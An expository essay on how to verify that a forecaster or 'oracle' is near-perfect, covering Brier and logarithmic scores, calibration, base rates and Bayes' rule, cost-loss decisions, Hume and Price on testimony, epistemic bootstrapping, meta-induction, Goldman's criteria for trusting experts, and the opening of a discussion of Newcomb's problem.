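# Can a Near-Perfect Forecaster Be Shown to Be One? Verifying Predictions to Very High Confidence

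## What it takes to establish that a forecaster is almost always right

Forecast verification is the practice of comparing forecasts with what happened to judge how good they were. Meteorologists built most of its tools. Brier (1950) proposed what is now called the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, and remarked there that verification had been controversial among meteorologists for more than half a century. Most verification work has a modest aim, such as finding out which of two weather models does better. A forecaster that is almost never wrong raises a harder problem, because the people who rely on it may stake everything on a single forecast. In this report, an oracle is any source that answers questions about the future, whether a person, an institution or a machine, and a near-perfect oracle is one that is wrong at most about once in a thousand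 forecasts.

Suppose an oracle announces on 5 March that a destructive earthquake will strike a certain city on 14 March. The inhabitants have nine days to decide whether to leave. Three questions bear on the decision. Is the oracle reliable, meaning that its forecasts generally come true? Is it reliable for this kind of forecast, about this city? And do the inhabitants have reason to believe both, and do they believe them?

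A forecaster can be right almost all the time overall and still be unreliable about rare events. Suppose an oracle makes 10,000 forecasts, 9,990 of quiet days and ten of earthquakes, and its only errors are five of the earthquake forecasts. It is right 99.95% of the time overall, but only half the time when it forecasts an earthquake. *Forecast verification*, an online handbook by meteorologists, warns that pooling results in this way tilts them towards the most common conditions, such as days without severe weather. It recommends splitting the record into groups of similar cases, as long as each group is large enough to give a trustworthy figure, and ten earthquake forecasts would hardly be enough.

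If the oracle has instead been right about earthquakes as often as about everything else, its reliability extends to the forecast for 14 March, but the inhabitants may still have no reason to think so. Its track record, the full list of past forecasts with their outcomes, may be in an archive that nobody in the city can open, or the oracle's owner may have published only the successes. The announcement is then almost certainly true, but the inhabitants have no more reason to believe it than if a stranger had made it. Even if they have the whole record, checked by people they trust, they may still stay at home.

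### Accuracy, calibration and sharpness

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that come true, and for rare events it is nearly worthless on its own. If earthquakes strike the city on one day in 10,000, a man who says "no earthquake" every morning is right 99.99% of the time. He is near-perfect by the definition above, though he never predicts an earthquake. *Forecast verification* gives a milder example, a made-up year of daily rain forecasts. They are right on 83% of days, but only 82 of the 120 forecasts of rain come true (68%). This narrower figure matters most to the inhabitants, who need to know how many of the earthquakes the oracle announced actually happened. They would also like to know how many earthquakes came unannounced, but that matters more on days when the oracle is silent.

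Many forecasters state probabilities, which can't be judged simply as right or wrong. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Sharpness is how close the stated probabilities are to 0 or 1. As an example, suppose three people each state the chance of rain in the city the evening before each of ten days, five of which turn out to be rainy.

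| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days with rain | On the right side of 50% | Calibrated | Average Brier penalty | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 50% on all ten days | 5 of 10 | never takes a side | yes | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Moderate | 80% on five days, 20% on five | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 | 8 of 10 | yes | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Bold | 99% on five days, 1% on five | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 | 8 of 10 | no | 0.20 | 0.93 |

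The moderate and bold forecasters are equally accurate. The bold one is sharper but miscalibrated, since it rained on only 80% of the days forecast to have a 99% chance of rain. The base-rate forecaster knows only how often it rains in general (the base rate) and gives that number every evening. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow. A similar earthquake forecaster would announce a risk of 0.01% every day for centuries, with excellent calibration, and would give 14 March the same risk as any other date. Brier wrote that a good match between stated and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful ones generally lie at the extremes.

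*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows that a forecaster can pass a standard calibration check even when every forecast is flawed. The paper simulates 10,000 days on which the weather varies around a value that a good meteorologist could know in advance, and compares four hypothetical forecasters. The "ideal" forecaster uses this value correctly. The "climatological" forecaster ignores it and gives the long-run spread of weather every day. The "unfocused" forecaster knows the value but adds a random distortion. The fourth assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students, one of whom aims too high, one too low, and one gives too wide a spread. The check records where each outcome falls within the range the forecaster gave, and these positions should be spread evenly. They were even, or visually indistinguishable from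 even, for all four forecasters, although every forecast by the students was off. Because errors in individual forecasts can cancel out across a record, a well-calibrated record does not establish that any particular forecast is reliable.

Gneiting and colleagues recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. A near-perfect oracle is the extreme case, with probabilities very close to 0 or 1 that the outcomes bear out. Such an oracle is possible only if the outcomes are nearly settled when it makes its forecasts. If the true chance of rain tomorrow is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% is as good as anyone can be, yet it will still stay dry two times in ten. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) proves that even a forecaster who states the true probabilities gets a penalty above zero when the outcomes are uncertain. If nothing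 on 5 March yet settles whether the ground will move on the 14th, no oracle can be near-perfect about it.

### Two ways of marking a forecast

The penalties in the table come from the two most common scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain, followed by rain, scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. (Brier's original formula gives figures twice as large. On that scale, his sample forecasts for ten days, three of them rainy, score 0.19, while a forecast of 30% every day would score 0.42.) The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so the same 80% forecast followed by rain scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22. The best score is again 0, but there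 is no upper limit, because a forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. Some plausible rules lack this property. If the reward were the probability given to the actual outcome, someone who thinks rain is 80% likely would expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for saying so, and 0.80 for claiming certainty. Even under a proper rule, a prize with a cut-off can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, as MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities*. He was leading his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament with a few games to go, and to protect his lead he submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. An official title of "near-perfect" for any oracle that scores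 above some mark could create the same problem.

The logarithmic score separates 99% from 99.99% confidence much more sharply than the Brier score does. If a forecaster says 99% and is wrong, the Brier penalty is 0.99² = 0.980. At 99.99%, it is 0.9998, only 2% more. The corresponding logarithmic penalties are 4.61 and 9.21, so the second is twice the first. The difference persists in long-run averages. If an oracle is right 99% of the time but claims 99.99%, its average Brier penalty is about 1% higher than if it had claimed 99%, and its average logarithmic penalty is about 65% higher. Anyone who wants to tell a 99% oracle from a 99.99% one should therefore use the logarithmic score, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends for cases where the gap between very low and extremely low probabilities matters.

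Earthquakes are such a case. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a true probability of 0.001, close to one estimate of the risk around L'Aquila in Italy in the days before the earthquake there. On average, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above any forecast more than twice the true probability, so a model that rules the earthquake out would beat one that puts the risk at 0.3%. *The problem with the Brier score* gives a similar example, with a true probability of 10% and forecasts of 0 and 25%, and concludes that nobody should trust the Brier score to choose between two forecasts. That seems too strong, since the score still ranks the true probability first, and the logarithmic score has its own weakness. Serafini and colleagues note that a few observations can unduly influence unbounded, likelihood-based measures,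 which include the logarithmic score. A near-perfect oracle makes only a few errors, and one made at 99.9999% confidence can outweigh years of good forecasts. MacKay mentions the usual precaution, Cromwell's rule, which is never to state a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

### From the record to a belief about 14 March

A score describes the past. To get from there to a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) about the coming earthquake, the inhabitants need Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 99% is 99 to 1. The rule is:

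posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Odds also show how large a step the last fraction of a percent is. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, an essay from the forecasting platform Metaculus, contrasts a move from 50% to 55% with one from 94.5% to 99.5%. Both are five points, but the first raises the odds by about a fifth and the second raises them nearly twelvefold. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes the odds from 99 to 999, so it requires evidence about ten times as strong.

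Before the announcement, with one earthquake in 10,000 days, the odds of an earthquake on 14 March are 1 to 9,999. Suppose the oracle announces 99.9% of real earthquakes and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet days. The likelihood ratio is 0.999 / 0.001 = 999, so the posterior odds are about 1 to 10, a probability of roughly 9%. The probability is this low because false alarms occur on about 0.1% of days and earthquakes on only 0.01%. For the announcement to justify 99.9% confidence, the likelihood ratio would have to be about ten million, which allows about one false alarm in ten million quiet days. The calculation changes if 99.9% is instead the share of past earthquake announcements that came true in places with the same base rate. That figure already reflects the rarity of earthquakes, so the inhabitants can use it directly, and multiplying by the prior odds would count the rarity twice.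 The right calculation therefore depends on which past cases the figure comes from, a group statisticians call the reference class.

Doubt about the oracle limits how confident people can be in its predictions. Suppose its earthquake announcements are right 99.9% of the time, and a city's inhabitants are 95% sure that this record is genuine and covers their city. If it doesn't, they treat the announcement as no evidence, and the probability of an earthquake stays at its prior value of 0.0001. Their credence in the earthquake is then 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.0001, or about 0.949. An infallible oracle would raise this only to 0.95. To reach 99.9%, they must reduce their combined doubt about fraud, luck, selective publication and the reference class to below one in a thousand. Luck is the easiest of these to address, because a long enough run of successes rules it out, but adding successes to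 a record that may be forged does not reduce the doubt about forgery.

### When the step from 99% to 99.9% matters

Whether the inhabitants need that much confidence depends on what they stand to lose. The standard tool is the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to Ångström in 1922. Leaving costs C whatever happens. Staying costs L if the earthquake comes and nothing if it does not. If the probability of the earthquake is p, the expected cost of staying is pL, so leaving is better when pL > C, or p > C/L.

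Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this to Aesop's fable. When six villagers run up the hill, each loses an hour of work worth $10, for a total of $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The ratio of the two costs is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his cries may then be false.

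For a city, the threshold is usually lower still. Suppose evacuating for a few days would cost $1 billion, and an earthquake with everyone at home would do harm equivalent to $200 billion. The inhabitants should then leave if the probability of an earthquake is above 0.5%. The 9% calculated earlier is well above that, so they should leave whether the oracle's prediction warrants 99% or 99.9% confidence.

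The difference between 99% and 99.9% matters if leaving is nearly as bad as staying. If the roads are closed and the only way out is a winter march over the mountains, with deaths and losses equivalent to $199 billion, the threshold becomes 99.5%. The inhabitants should then stay at 99% and leave at 99.9%.

The extra confidence also matters when the stakes are extreme and the oracle predicts safety. Suppose the ground has begun to shake, leaving still costs $1 billion, and the oracle predicts that no earthquake will follow. If the inhabitants are 99% confident in the prediction, a 1% risk remains. That is twice the 0.5% threshold, so they should leave anyway. At 99.9% confidence, the remaining risk is 0.1% and they can stay. The expected loss from staying falls from $2 billion to $200 million, and in both cases it is proportional to the value of what the earthquake would destroy.

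All this assumes that people act on the probabilities. Roulston and Smith also modelled a public that becomes less willing to respond as false alarms become more frequent. In their simplest version, where every forecast probability from 0 to 1 is equally common and protection is cheap, the best threshold for a warning is about 58%, far above C/L. They note that this is close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. The match is suggestive at most, because they assumed the form of the public's response, which they say is poorly understood. When they made high-probability forecasts rare, as they are for extreme events, and the public very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5%. Even so, a city that evacuates whenever the risk exceeds 0.5% may have up to 199 false alarms for each earthquake, and its inhabitants must still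 be willing to leave after all of them.

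## Philosophical arguments about believing a reliable source

The best-known philosophical argument about believing improbable reports is in "Of Miracles", a chapter of the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume was writing about the evidence for religious miracles, but he added at the end that his argument applied equally to prophecies. He argued that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event it reports. Under this rule, the hearer judges whether it is less likely that the event happened or that the witness is wrong, and rejects the less likely one.

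### Hume's calculation and Price's reply

The rule is exactly right for an oracle that answers yes or no. Suppose people repeatedly ask an oracle whether a certain event is about to happen. The event happens once in a million times, and the oracle is wrong 0.1% of the time, whether or not the event is coming. In a billion questions, the event happens 1,000 times, and the oracle announces it 999 times. The oracle also announces the event falsely in 999,999 of the other 999,999,000 cases. Only 999 of its 1,000,998 announcements are therefore true. An announcement makes the event about a thousand times more likely, but its probability is still only about 0.1%.

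More generally, if the base rate is p and the error rate is e, true announcements make up a share p(1 − e) of all answers and false ones a share (1 − p)e. The first share is larger exactly when p is larger than e. An announcement therefore makes the event more likely than not only if the oracle's errors are rarer than the event, as Hume's rule requires. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, makes the same point with a medical test for a one-in-a-million genetic condition. He credits Hume with implicitly identifying the base rate fallacy, the habit of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is.

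The philosopher of science John Earman strongly criticizes Hume's chapter in *Hume's Abject Failure*, but he agrees that for any witness who is sometimes wrong, some story is too improbable to believe on that witness's word. He rejects the claim that some possible stories are too improbable for any witness to make credible, because a smaller error rate can always make up for a smaller base rate.

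Hume's most mathematical critic was Richard Price, the minister who prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication. According to *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018), Price wrote roughly half of that essay himself, partly to refute Hume on miracles. Price pointed out that people constantly and rightly believe reports of things that were extremely improbable beforehand. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a witness who names the winning ticket correctly 99.9% of the time reports that ticket 79 has won. The probability that ticket 79 would win was one in a million, far lower than the one in a thousand chance that the witness is wrong, so Hume's rule seems to imply that we shouldn't believe the report.

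It would be a mistake to reject a reliable witness's report that ticket 79 won a lottery just because that ticket was unlikely to win. In a billion draws of a million-ticket lottery, ticket 79 wins 1,000 times, and a witness who is right 99.9% of the time correctly reports 999 of those wins. The witness also makes 999,999 errors in the other draws, but these are spread over all the losing tickets, so only about one names ticket 79. A report that ticket 79 won is therefore true about 999 times in 1,000.

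| In a billion cases | True announcements | False announcements of the same thing | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question about a one-in-a-million event | 999 | 999,999 | 0.1% |
| Lottery, errors scattered evenly | 999 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Lottery, every error names ticket 79 | 999 | 999,999 | 0.1% |

The witness in the last row has "some interest in choosing 79", a phrase Earman takes from the mathematician Laplace. For instance, the witness may have bet on that ticket and be tempted to announce it falsely. This witness is as accurate overall as the one in the row above, but the report is no stronger evidence than the yes/no oracle's.

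Price recognized that a witness might lie, but thought that if the witness was honest, the improbability of the event made no difference. In one of his examples, a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that someone has drawn the only black ball from a heap of 99 white balls and one black. Price thought this report was 90% credible. In fact it is true only one time in twelve, because every error about a white ball produces the same false report, "black". In a similar case with one white ball among 1,000, Earman calculates a probability of 1 in 112.

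Millican gives an example that falls between the lottery and the heap of balls. A newspaper reports a daily draw with four very unequally likely outcomes, and its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones. Suppose each outcome is a hundred times rarer than the one before, and the paper is right 97% of the time. A report of the second most likely outcome is then true about 49% of the time, although the paper's 3% error rate is three times that outcome's probability of about 1%. Hume's rule is too strict here by a factor of three, because only a third of the errors produce this report. In the lottery it is too strict by a factor of nearly a million.

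Which calculation applies to a forecast therefore depends on how often the oracle would make that exact announcement if it were false. The likelihood ratio is (1 − e)/f, where e is the oracle's error rate and f is the probability of this particular false announcement. For a yes/no question, f equals e, and for a fair lottery, f is e divided among all the losing tickets.

So the same words can deserve very different credence depending on the question they answer. Suppose the oracle says that an earthquake will strike the city on 14 March. If the question was "Will there be an earthquake on 14 March?", the oracle could give a false alarm in only one way, and Hume's calculation applies. If the question was "On what date will the next earthquake strike?", it had thousands of dates to choose from. If its rare errors scatter over those dates in proportion to how likely each one is, the forecast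 is about 99.9% credible, as in Price's lottery. But its errors may cluster. Suppose the base rate is one earthquake in 10,000 days, and the oracle's errors always name one of the next ten days, each equally often. If 14 March is one of those days, the oracle would be right only about half the time when it named that date. Knowing that it is right 99.9% of the time overall isn't enough to distinguish these cases. A page at Internet Infidels, a secularist website, similarly explains that lotteries differ from miracles because people are reported to have won the lottery about as often as they win it, whereas false reports of miracles are common.

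The problem does not arise if the accuracy figure is the share of past announcements of the same kind that came true, as in the earlier earthquake example. Price imagined a newspaper whose reports of uncommon events, such as a woman giving birth to three children, are true two times in three. If it prints nine such reports, six should be true, however uncommon the events were. Price was right about this, but Millican notes that he seems to treat the chance that a witness will report correctly as if it were the chance that a given report is correct.

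The estimated base rate may be wrong. Hume discusses an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, and says that he "reasoned justly", since nothing like it had happened in his climate. But the prince was wrong, because his experience covered only warm countries. The inhabitants of a city whose records cover two quiet centuries may likewise dismiss a true warning because their estimate of the base rate is far too low.

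### Reliability that nobody has evidence of

All these calculations use the oracle's error rate, which the hearers may have no means of knowing. In 1980 the American philosopher Laurence BonJour described a hypothetical man, Norman, who has no means of knowing his own reliability. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence for or against the claims that clairvoyance exists and that he has it. One day his clairvoyance produces a true belief that the President is in New York City.

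BonJour was arguing against reliabilism. In the basic version that *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* sets out, a belief is justified if it results from a highly reliable process and the believer has no defeaters, meaning no reasons to doubt it. The theory is externalist because the believer need not know that the process is reliable. Samantha, another of BonJour's clairvoyants, believes that the President is in New York despite strong evidence that he is elsewhere, so she has a defeater and her belief is not justified. Norman has no such evidence, so reliabilism implies that his belief is justified. BonJour thought this was plainly wrong, because from Norman's own point of view it is an accident that his belief is true, and he is irresponsible to hold it.

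BonJour supported this with a hypothetical bet. Suppose Norman also believes, on fairly good ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and he must stake a great deal of money, or even someone's life, on one of the two beliefs. His belief about the President is much more likely to be true, but BonJour held that betting on the Attorney General would be more reasonable, because that is the only belief Norman has any reason to trust. People who must decide whether to leave their homes on the word of an oracle they know nothing about face much the same choice.

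Externalists reply that BonJour confuses forming a belief responsibly with forming it in a way that connects the believer to the facts. Someone can do the second without the first, and the second may be what matters for knowledge. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour's objections do not seriously threaten externalism because they depend on a highly questionable view of what rationality and responsibility require. BonJour later narrowed his claim. In a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour*, he allowed that externalists may have workable conceptions of knowledge and justification, but insisted that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion".

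This narrower claim is enough for the inhabitants of the city. Two cities might each have an untested oracle, one near-perfect and the other a fraud, whose announcements sound exactly the same. A reliabilist can say that only the people in the first city are justified in believing what they hear. But people in both cities would have to find out whether their own oracle is reliable before they could use this to decide what to do.

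### Why an instrument's own readings cannot certify it

Checking an oracle's past statements can fail as a test of its reliability if the oracle is the only source used to check them. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel published an example in 2000. A driver called Roxanne has a fuel gauge that is reliable, though she has no evidence that it is. On the first day it reads "full". She believes on that basis that the tank is full, notes that the gauge also reads "full", and infers that the gauge was right. She does the same every day, never checking the tank in any other way, and after ten days she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record and is reliable.

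She has learned nothing about whether the gauge is reliable. Vogel calls this reasoning bootstrapping, and it is a problem for reliabilism because every step seems legitimate. Her eyesight justifies her belief that the gauge reads "full". If a reliable process can justify a belief without any evidence of its reliability, her use of the gauge also justifies her belief that the tank is full. Simple logic then lets her conclude that the gauge is right this time, and after ten such cases she makes an ordinary generalization that it is reliable.

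Stewart Cohen argues that the problem arises not only for reliabilism but for any theory on which a source can justify beliefs without prior justification for believing that the source is reliable. He calls this basic justification. Denying basic justification also creates a difficulty, because if we had to establish that our eyes were reliable before believing anything we saw, it is hard to see how we could begin. Some philosophers respond that we have a priori justification, independent of experience, for believing that perception is reliable. This might work for eyesight, but it would be strange to claim such justification for an oracle.

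Roxanne's procedure compares the gauge's reading with itself, so it would give ten agreements out of ten whether the gauge worked or was stuck. The evidence has probability 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and by Bayes' rule no number of repetitions would change the odds that the gauge works. If she dipped a stick into the tank each day, a broken gauge would probably disagree with the stick at some point, so agreement would be evidence that the gauge works. Even without a stick, she might notice that the gauge had read "full" throughout a 500-mile journey. Checking the readings against one another can therefore expose a bad gauge, provided she also uses something else she knows, such as how far she has driven.

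An oracle's record could have Roxanne's defect without anyone noticing. If the only evidence of what happened after past forecasts comes from the oracle or its owner, the record may list a thousand successes with no independent evidence for any of them, just as Roxanne had only her gauge's readings. Asking the oracle to confirm a forecast adds no independent evidence either. People can, in principle, easily check earthquake forecasts for themselves because they can feel the ground move. They still rely on their senses and memories to do this, but they already relied on these before the oracle arrived.

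### Following whichever predictor has done best

Even if the inhabitants have checked the oracle's past forecasts themselves and found them all correct, they still have to infer that it will be right next time. Hume questioned this kind of inference from past experience to the future, known as induction. He argued that any attempt to justify induction by its past success would itself rely on induction.

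Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, tried to avoid the circle by arguing that induction was the best alternative available, since if any method of prediction could succeed, induction would. An obvious objection is that a clairvoyant might succeed where reasoning from past events failed. According to *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Reichenbach answered in 1949 that an inductive reasoner could find the clairvoyant by applying induction to how well methods of prediction had worked. After noticing that the clairvoyant was right time after time, we would start to follow the predictions, even without knowing how the power worked. Reichenbach did not develop the idea further.

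Gerhard Schurz has developed a theory of choosing among predictors by their past success, which he calls meta-induction. Ordinary induction, by contrast, predicts events from past events. In *Meta-Induction*, Schurz (2020) describes the simplest version, "imitate the best", in which a follower adopts the next prediction of whichever predictor has been most successful so far. This works well if one predictor eventually takes the lead and keeps it, but it can fail badly if the lead changes. For example, suppose a follower chooses between predictors A and B, and picks A whenever they are level. In the first round A is wrong and B is right, so the follower switches to B. In the second round B is wrong and A is right, so they are level again. If this pattern continues, each predictor is right half the time and the follower is always wrong.

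To prevent this, the follower can take a weighted average of the predictions. In Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz (2018), each prediction receives a loss between 0 and 1, and a predictor's success is the average of 1 minus its loss. The only other condition is that the loss is convex, which means that the average of two predictions never has a greater loss than the average of their losses. The Brier penalty is one suitable loss. The follower gives weight only to the predictors that have done better than the follower has, and more weight to those further ahead.

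With n predictors and t rounds, the follower's average success under this rule falls short of the best predictor's by at most √(n/t). Computer scientists call this shortfall "regret". The guarantee holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent who wants the follower to fail. The proof bounds the sum of the squares of all positive leads, where a predictor's lead is the follower's total loss minus the predictor's. Because the weights are proportional to the positive leads and the loss is convex, the weighted sum of the changes in the leads is never positive. The sum of squares therefore grows each round by at most the squares of those changes, which are at most 1 for each predictor and so at most n in total. After t rounds the sum is at most nt, so no lead can exceed √(nt), and dividing by t gives the bound.

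Schurz hopes to escape Hume's circle because the follower does not have to assume that the future will resemble the past. In the long run, the follower will do as well as a successful clairvoyant if there is one among the predictors, and otherwise as well as the best predictor available. *The meta-inductive justification of induction*, a 2020 paper in the journal *Episteme*, concludes that the argument comes remarkably close to justifying induction. One of its qualifications is that scientific prediction must have been significantly more successful than its rivals so far.

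The guarantee is much weaker as a reason to act on any one forecast. With ten predictors, the bound after 1,000 rounds is 0.1, which is too large to distinguish 99% from 99.9%. Reducing it to 0.001 takes ten million rounds, or about 27,000 years of daily forecasts. Other ways of setting the weights give smaller numbers, but they also limit only the total shortfall, and a large part of that may occur on a single day. The guarantee is also only that the follower will do almost as well as the best predictor available, which may itself be poor.

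A simpler case shows that even very strong guarantees have this limitation. Suppose that 1,000 people claim to be oracles and answer yes-or-no questions. One of them is never wrong, but nobody knows which. A follower who always goes with the majority of those who have not yet made a mistake will make at most nine mistakes, however many questions are asked, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining claimants. But the follower doesn't know which questions those mistakes will fall on, and the question about 14 March could be one of them.

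Meta-induction also needs access to the predictors. Schurz claims optimality only among methods whose predictions and records the follower can obtain, so the follower can't use a near-perfect oracle with a secret archive. The pool of predictors also has to be reasonably stable. Sterkenburg (2018), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz's argument needs a notion of optimality that can handle an expanding pool. If a new self-declared oracle arrives every day, n grows as fast as t, so √(n/t) in the bound above stays at 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

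### Goldman's five sources of evidence

People deciding whether to trust an oracle usually have more evidence than its track record. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice, someone with no usable opinions about a subject, can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. The hardest case for these sources is an oracle that cannot explain itself. Suppose it predicts an earthquake on 14 March, while local seismologists say there is no sign of one.

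Goldman accepts that novices usually can't judge experts' arguments directly, since they can't tell whether the premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. But novices may be able to judge how the experts perform in a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, this is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman also warns that quick and fluent answers may reflect only skill or coaching. This kind of evidence can mislead when one source is a silent oracle. Unlike the seismologists, the oracle can't explain its view or answer questions, so it will lose every debate, whether it is a fraud or right 999 times in 1,000.

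Earman shows that several independent witnesses can in principle establish an event far too improbable for any one of them to establish, as long as each is more likely to report it when it happens than when it doesn't. If the yes/no oracle with the 0.1% error rate announces the one-in-a-million event, the event's probability is 0.1%. If a second, independent oracle of the same quality agrees, the probability rises to about 50%, and with a third it reaches 99.9%.

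All of this depends on the sources being independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but once a novice has heard him, their agreement adds no evidence. A second expert's agreement counts only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Novices can sometimes tell that this is so from how the experts reached their views, for example if two scientists ran separate experiments. If oracles can't explain themselves, novices can only check whether they have made the same mistakes in the past. Near-perfect oracles make very few mistakes to compare, and even a small overlap makes their agreement much weaker evidence. If one in ten of the first oracle's false alarms coincided with a false alarm from the second, their agreement on the one-in-a-million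 event would raise its probability to about 1%, not 50%.

Third-party assessments include degrees and professional qualifications. Goldman regards these as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. An oracle with no recognizable method would fail such an examination. Its makers might hire statisticians to certify it, but the statisticians would have to rely on its past forecasts, so their certificate would be no stronger evidence than those forecasts.

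Evidence about interests is often easier for novices to obtain. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The oracle in the city may have no interests of its own, but its owner may sell evacuation insurance or may have promised investors a spectacular success. Such an owner is like the witness who has a bet on ticket 79. The oracle's record may be excellent on every other subject and still provide little support for the one announcement the owner profits from. Finding no such interest removes a reason for distrust but doesn't show that the oracle can predict earthquakes.

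This leaves the track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source of evidence. He argues that novices can use it even though they often can't tell whether an expert's answers are correct, because a statement they can't check at one time may be one they can check later. His example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether it would happen, but on the day anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it does. If someone's statements of this kind repeatedly turn out to be true, novices can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that this person has some special way of knowing.

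This works just as well for an oracle that cannot explain itself. It also avoids Roxanne's mistake, because the novices check the sky rather than the oracle's own account of what happened. Goldman adds that a correct answer is unlikely to be a lucky guess when there are very many possible answers, as with the question of how to land a spacecraft on the moon. A correct prediction of the date and place of an eclipse is therefore unlikely to be luck, but a correct prediction of "no earthquake tomorrow" could easily be. The number of correct answers needed to reach 99.9% confidence is a statistical question.

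Goldman concedes that track records are often unavailable. A juror who hears two expert witnesses cannot look up how often each has been right. The earthquake forecast for 14 March raises a further difficulty, because it can be checked only on that day, when it is too late to leave. Until then the inhabitants must judge it by other forecasts, and they need some reason to think that those were of the same kind. An astronomer can give such a reason for eclipses by explaining that her next prediction uses the same orbits and calculations as the last. She can also explain why her success with eclipses is no evidence that she can predict earthquakes. If an oracle has correctly predicted a thousand eclipses but cannot explain how, its hearers can't tell whether it can also predict earthquakes, or their own decisions, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem.

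## Whether a predictor's record applies to the person choosing: Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a person faces two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already studied the person and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the person to take that box alone. The contents can no longer change. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of the problem in 1969.

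Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. People who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1 million, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. But whatever is in the opaque box, taking both yields $1,000 more. Both sides accept that the chooser is confident in the predictor, and this is the premise that bears on oracles. The predictor's record comes from predictions about other people, so the chooser must decide whether it also holds for her, much as the city's inhabitants must decide whether past forecasts are evidence about 14 March.

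The confidence required is only slightly above 50%. Let R be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice she makes. If she takes one box, she can expect R × $1,000,000. If she takes both, she can expect $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. The first amount is larger when 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. At R = 0.9, the amounts are $900,000 and $101,000. Evidential decision theory compares the options by these expected amounts, so it recommends one box when R is above 0.5005. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, so it recommends both boxes at any R, and the two theories conflict above that threshold.

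### Doubts about the premise

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal quotes three philosophers who doubted that anyone could be in this position. One of them, J. L. Mackie, wrote in 1977 that "no conceivable kind of situation" satisfies everything the problem naturally seems to specify. Another, Arif Ahmed, was discussing a predictor that is right only 90% of the time when he called the problem a "science-fictional situation" that no real person has faced or ever will.

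"Does Newcomb's Problem Actually Exist?", José Luis Bermúdez's chapter in Ahmed's collection *Newcomb's Problem*, raises the doubt most relevant to oracles. The calculation above needs the probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and the probability if she takes both. Bermúdez examined the real-life cases that other philosophers had proposed and concluded that none of them was a Newcomb problem. He challenged his opponents to describe one in full, including how a rational person could come to hold those two probabilities.

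Neal accepts the challenge and first lists the conditions the problem requires. Condition (i) is that the predictor is right with the same probability R about people who take one box and people who take both. When the philosopher Robert Stalnaker first heard of the problem, he assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes, so that a predictor could be right about 90% of the time by always saying "both". Condition (i) rules out such a predictor, just as it would rule out the man who says "no earthquake" every morning.

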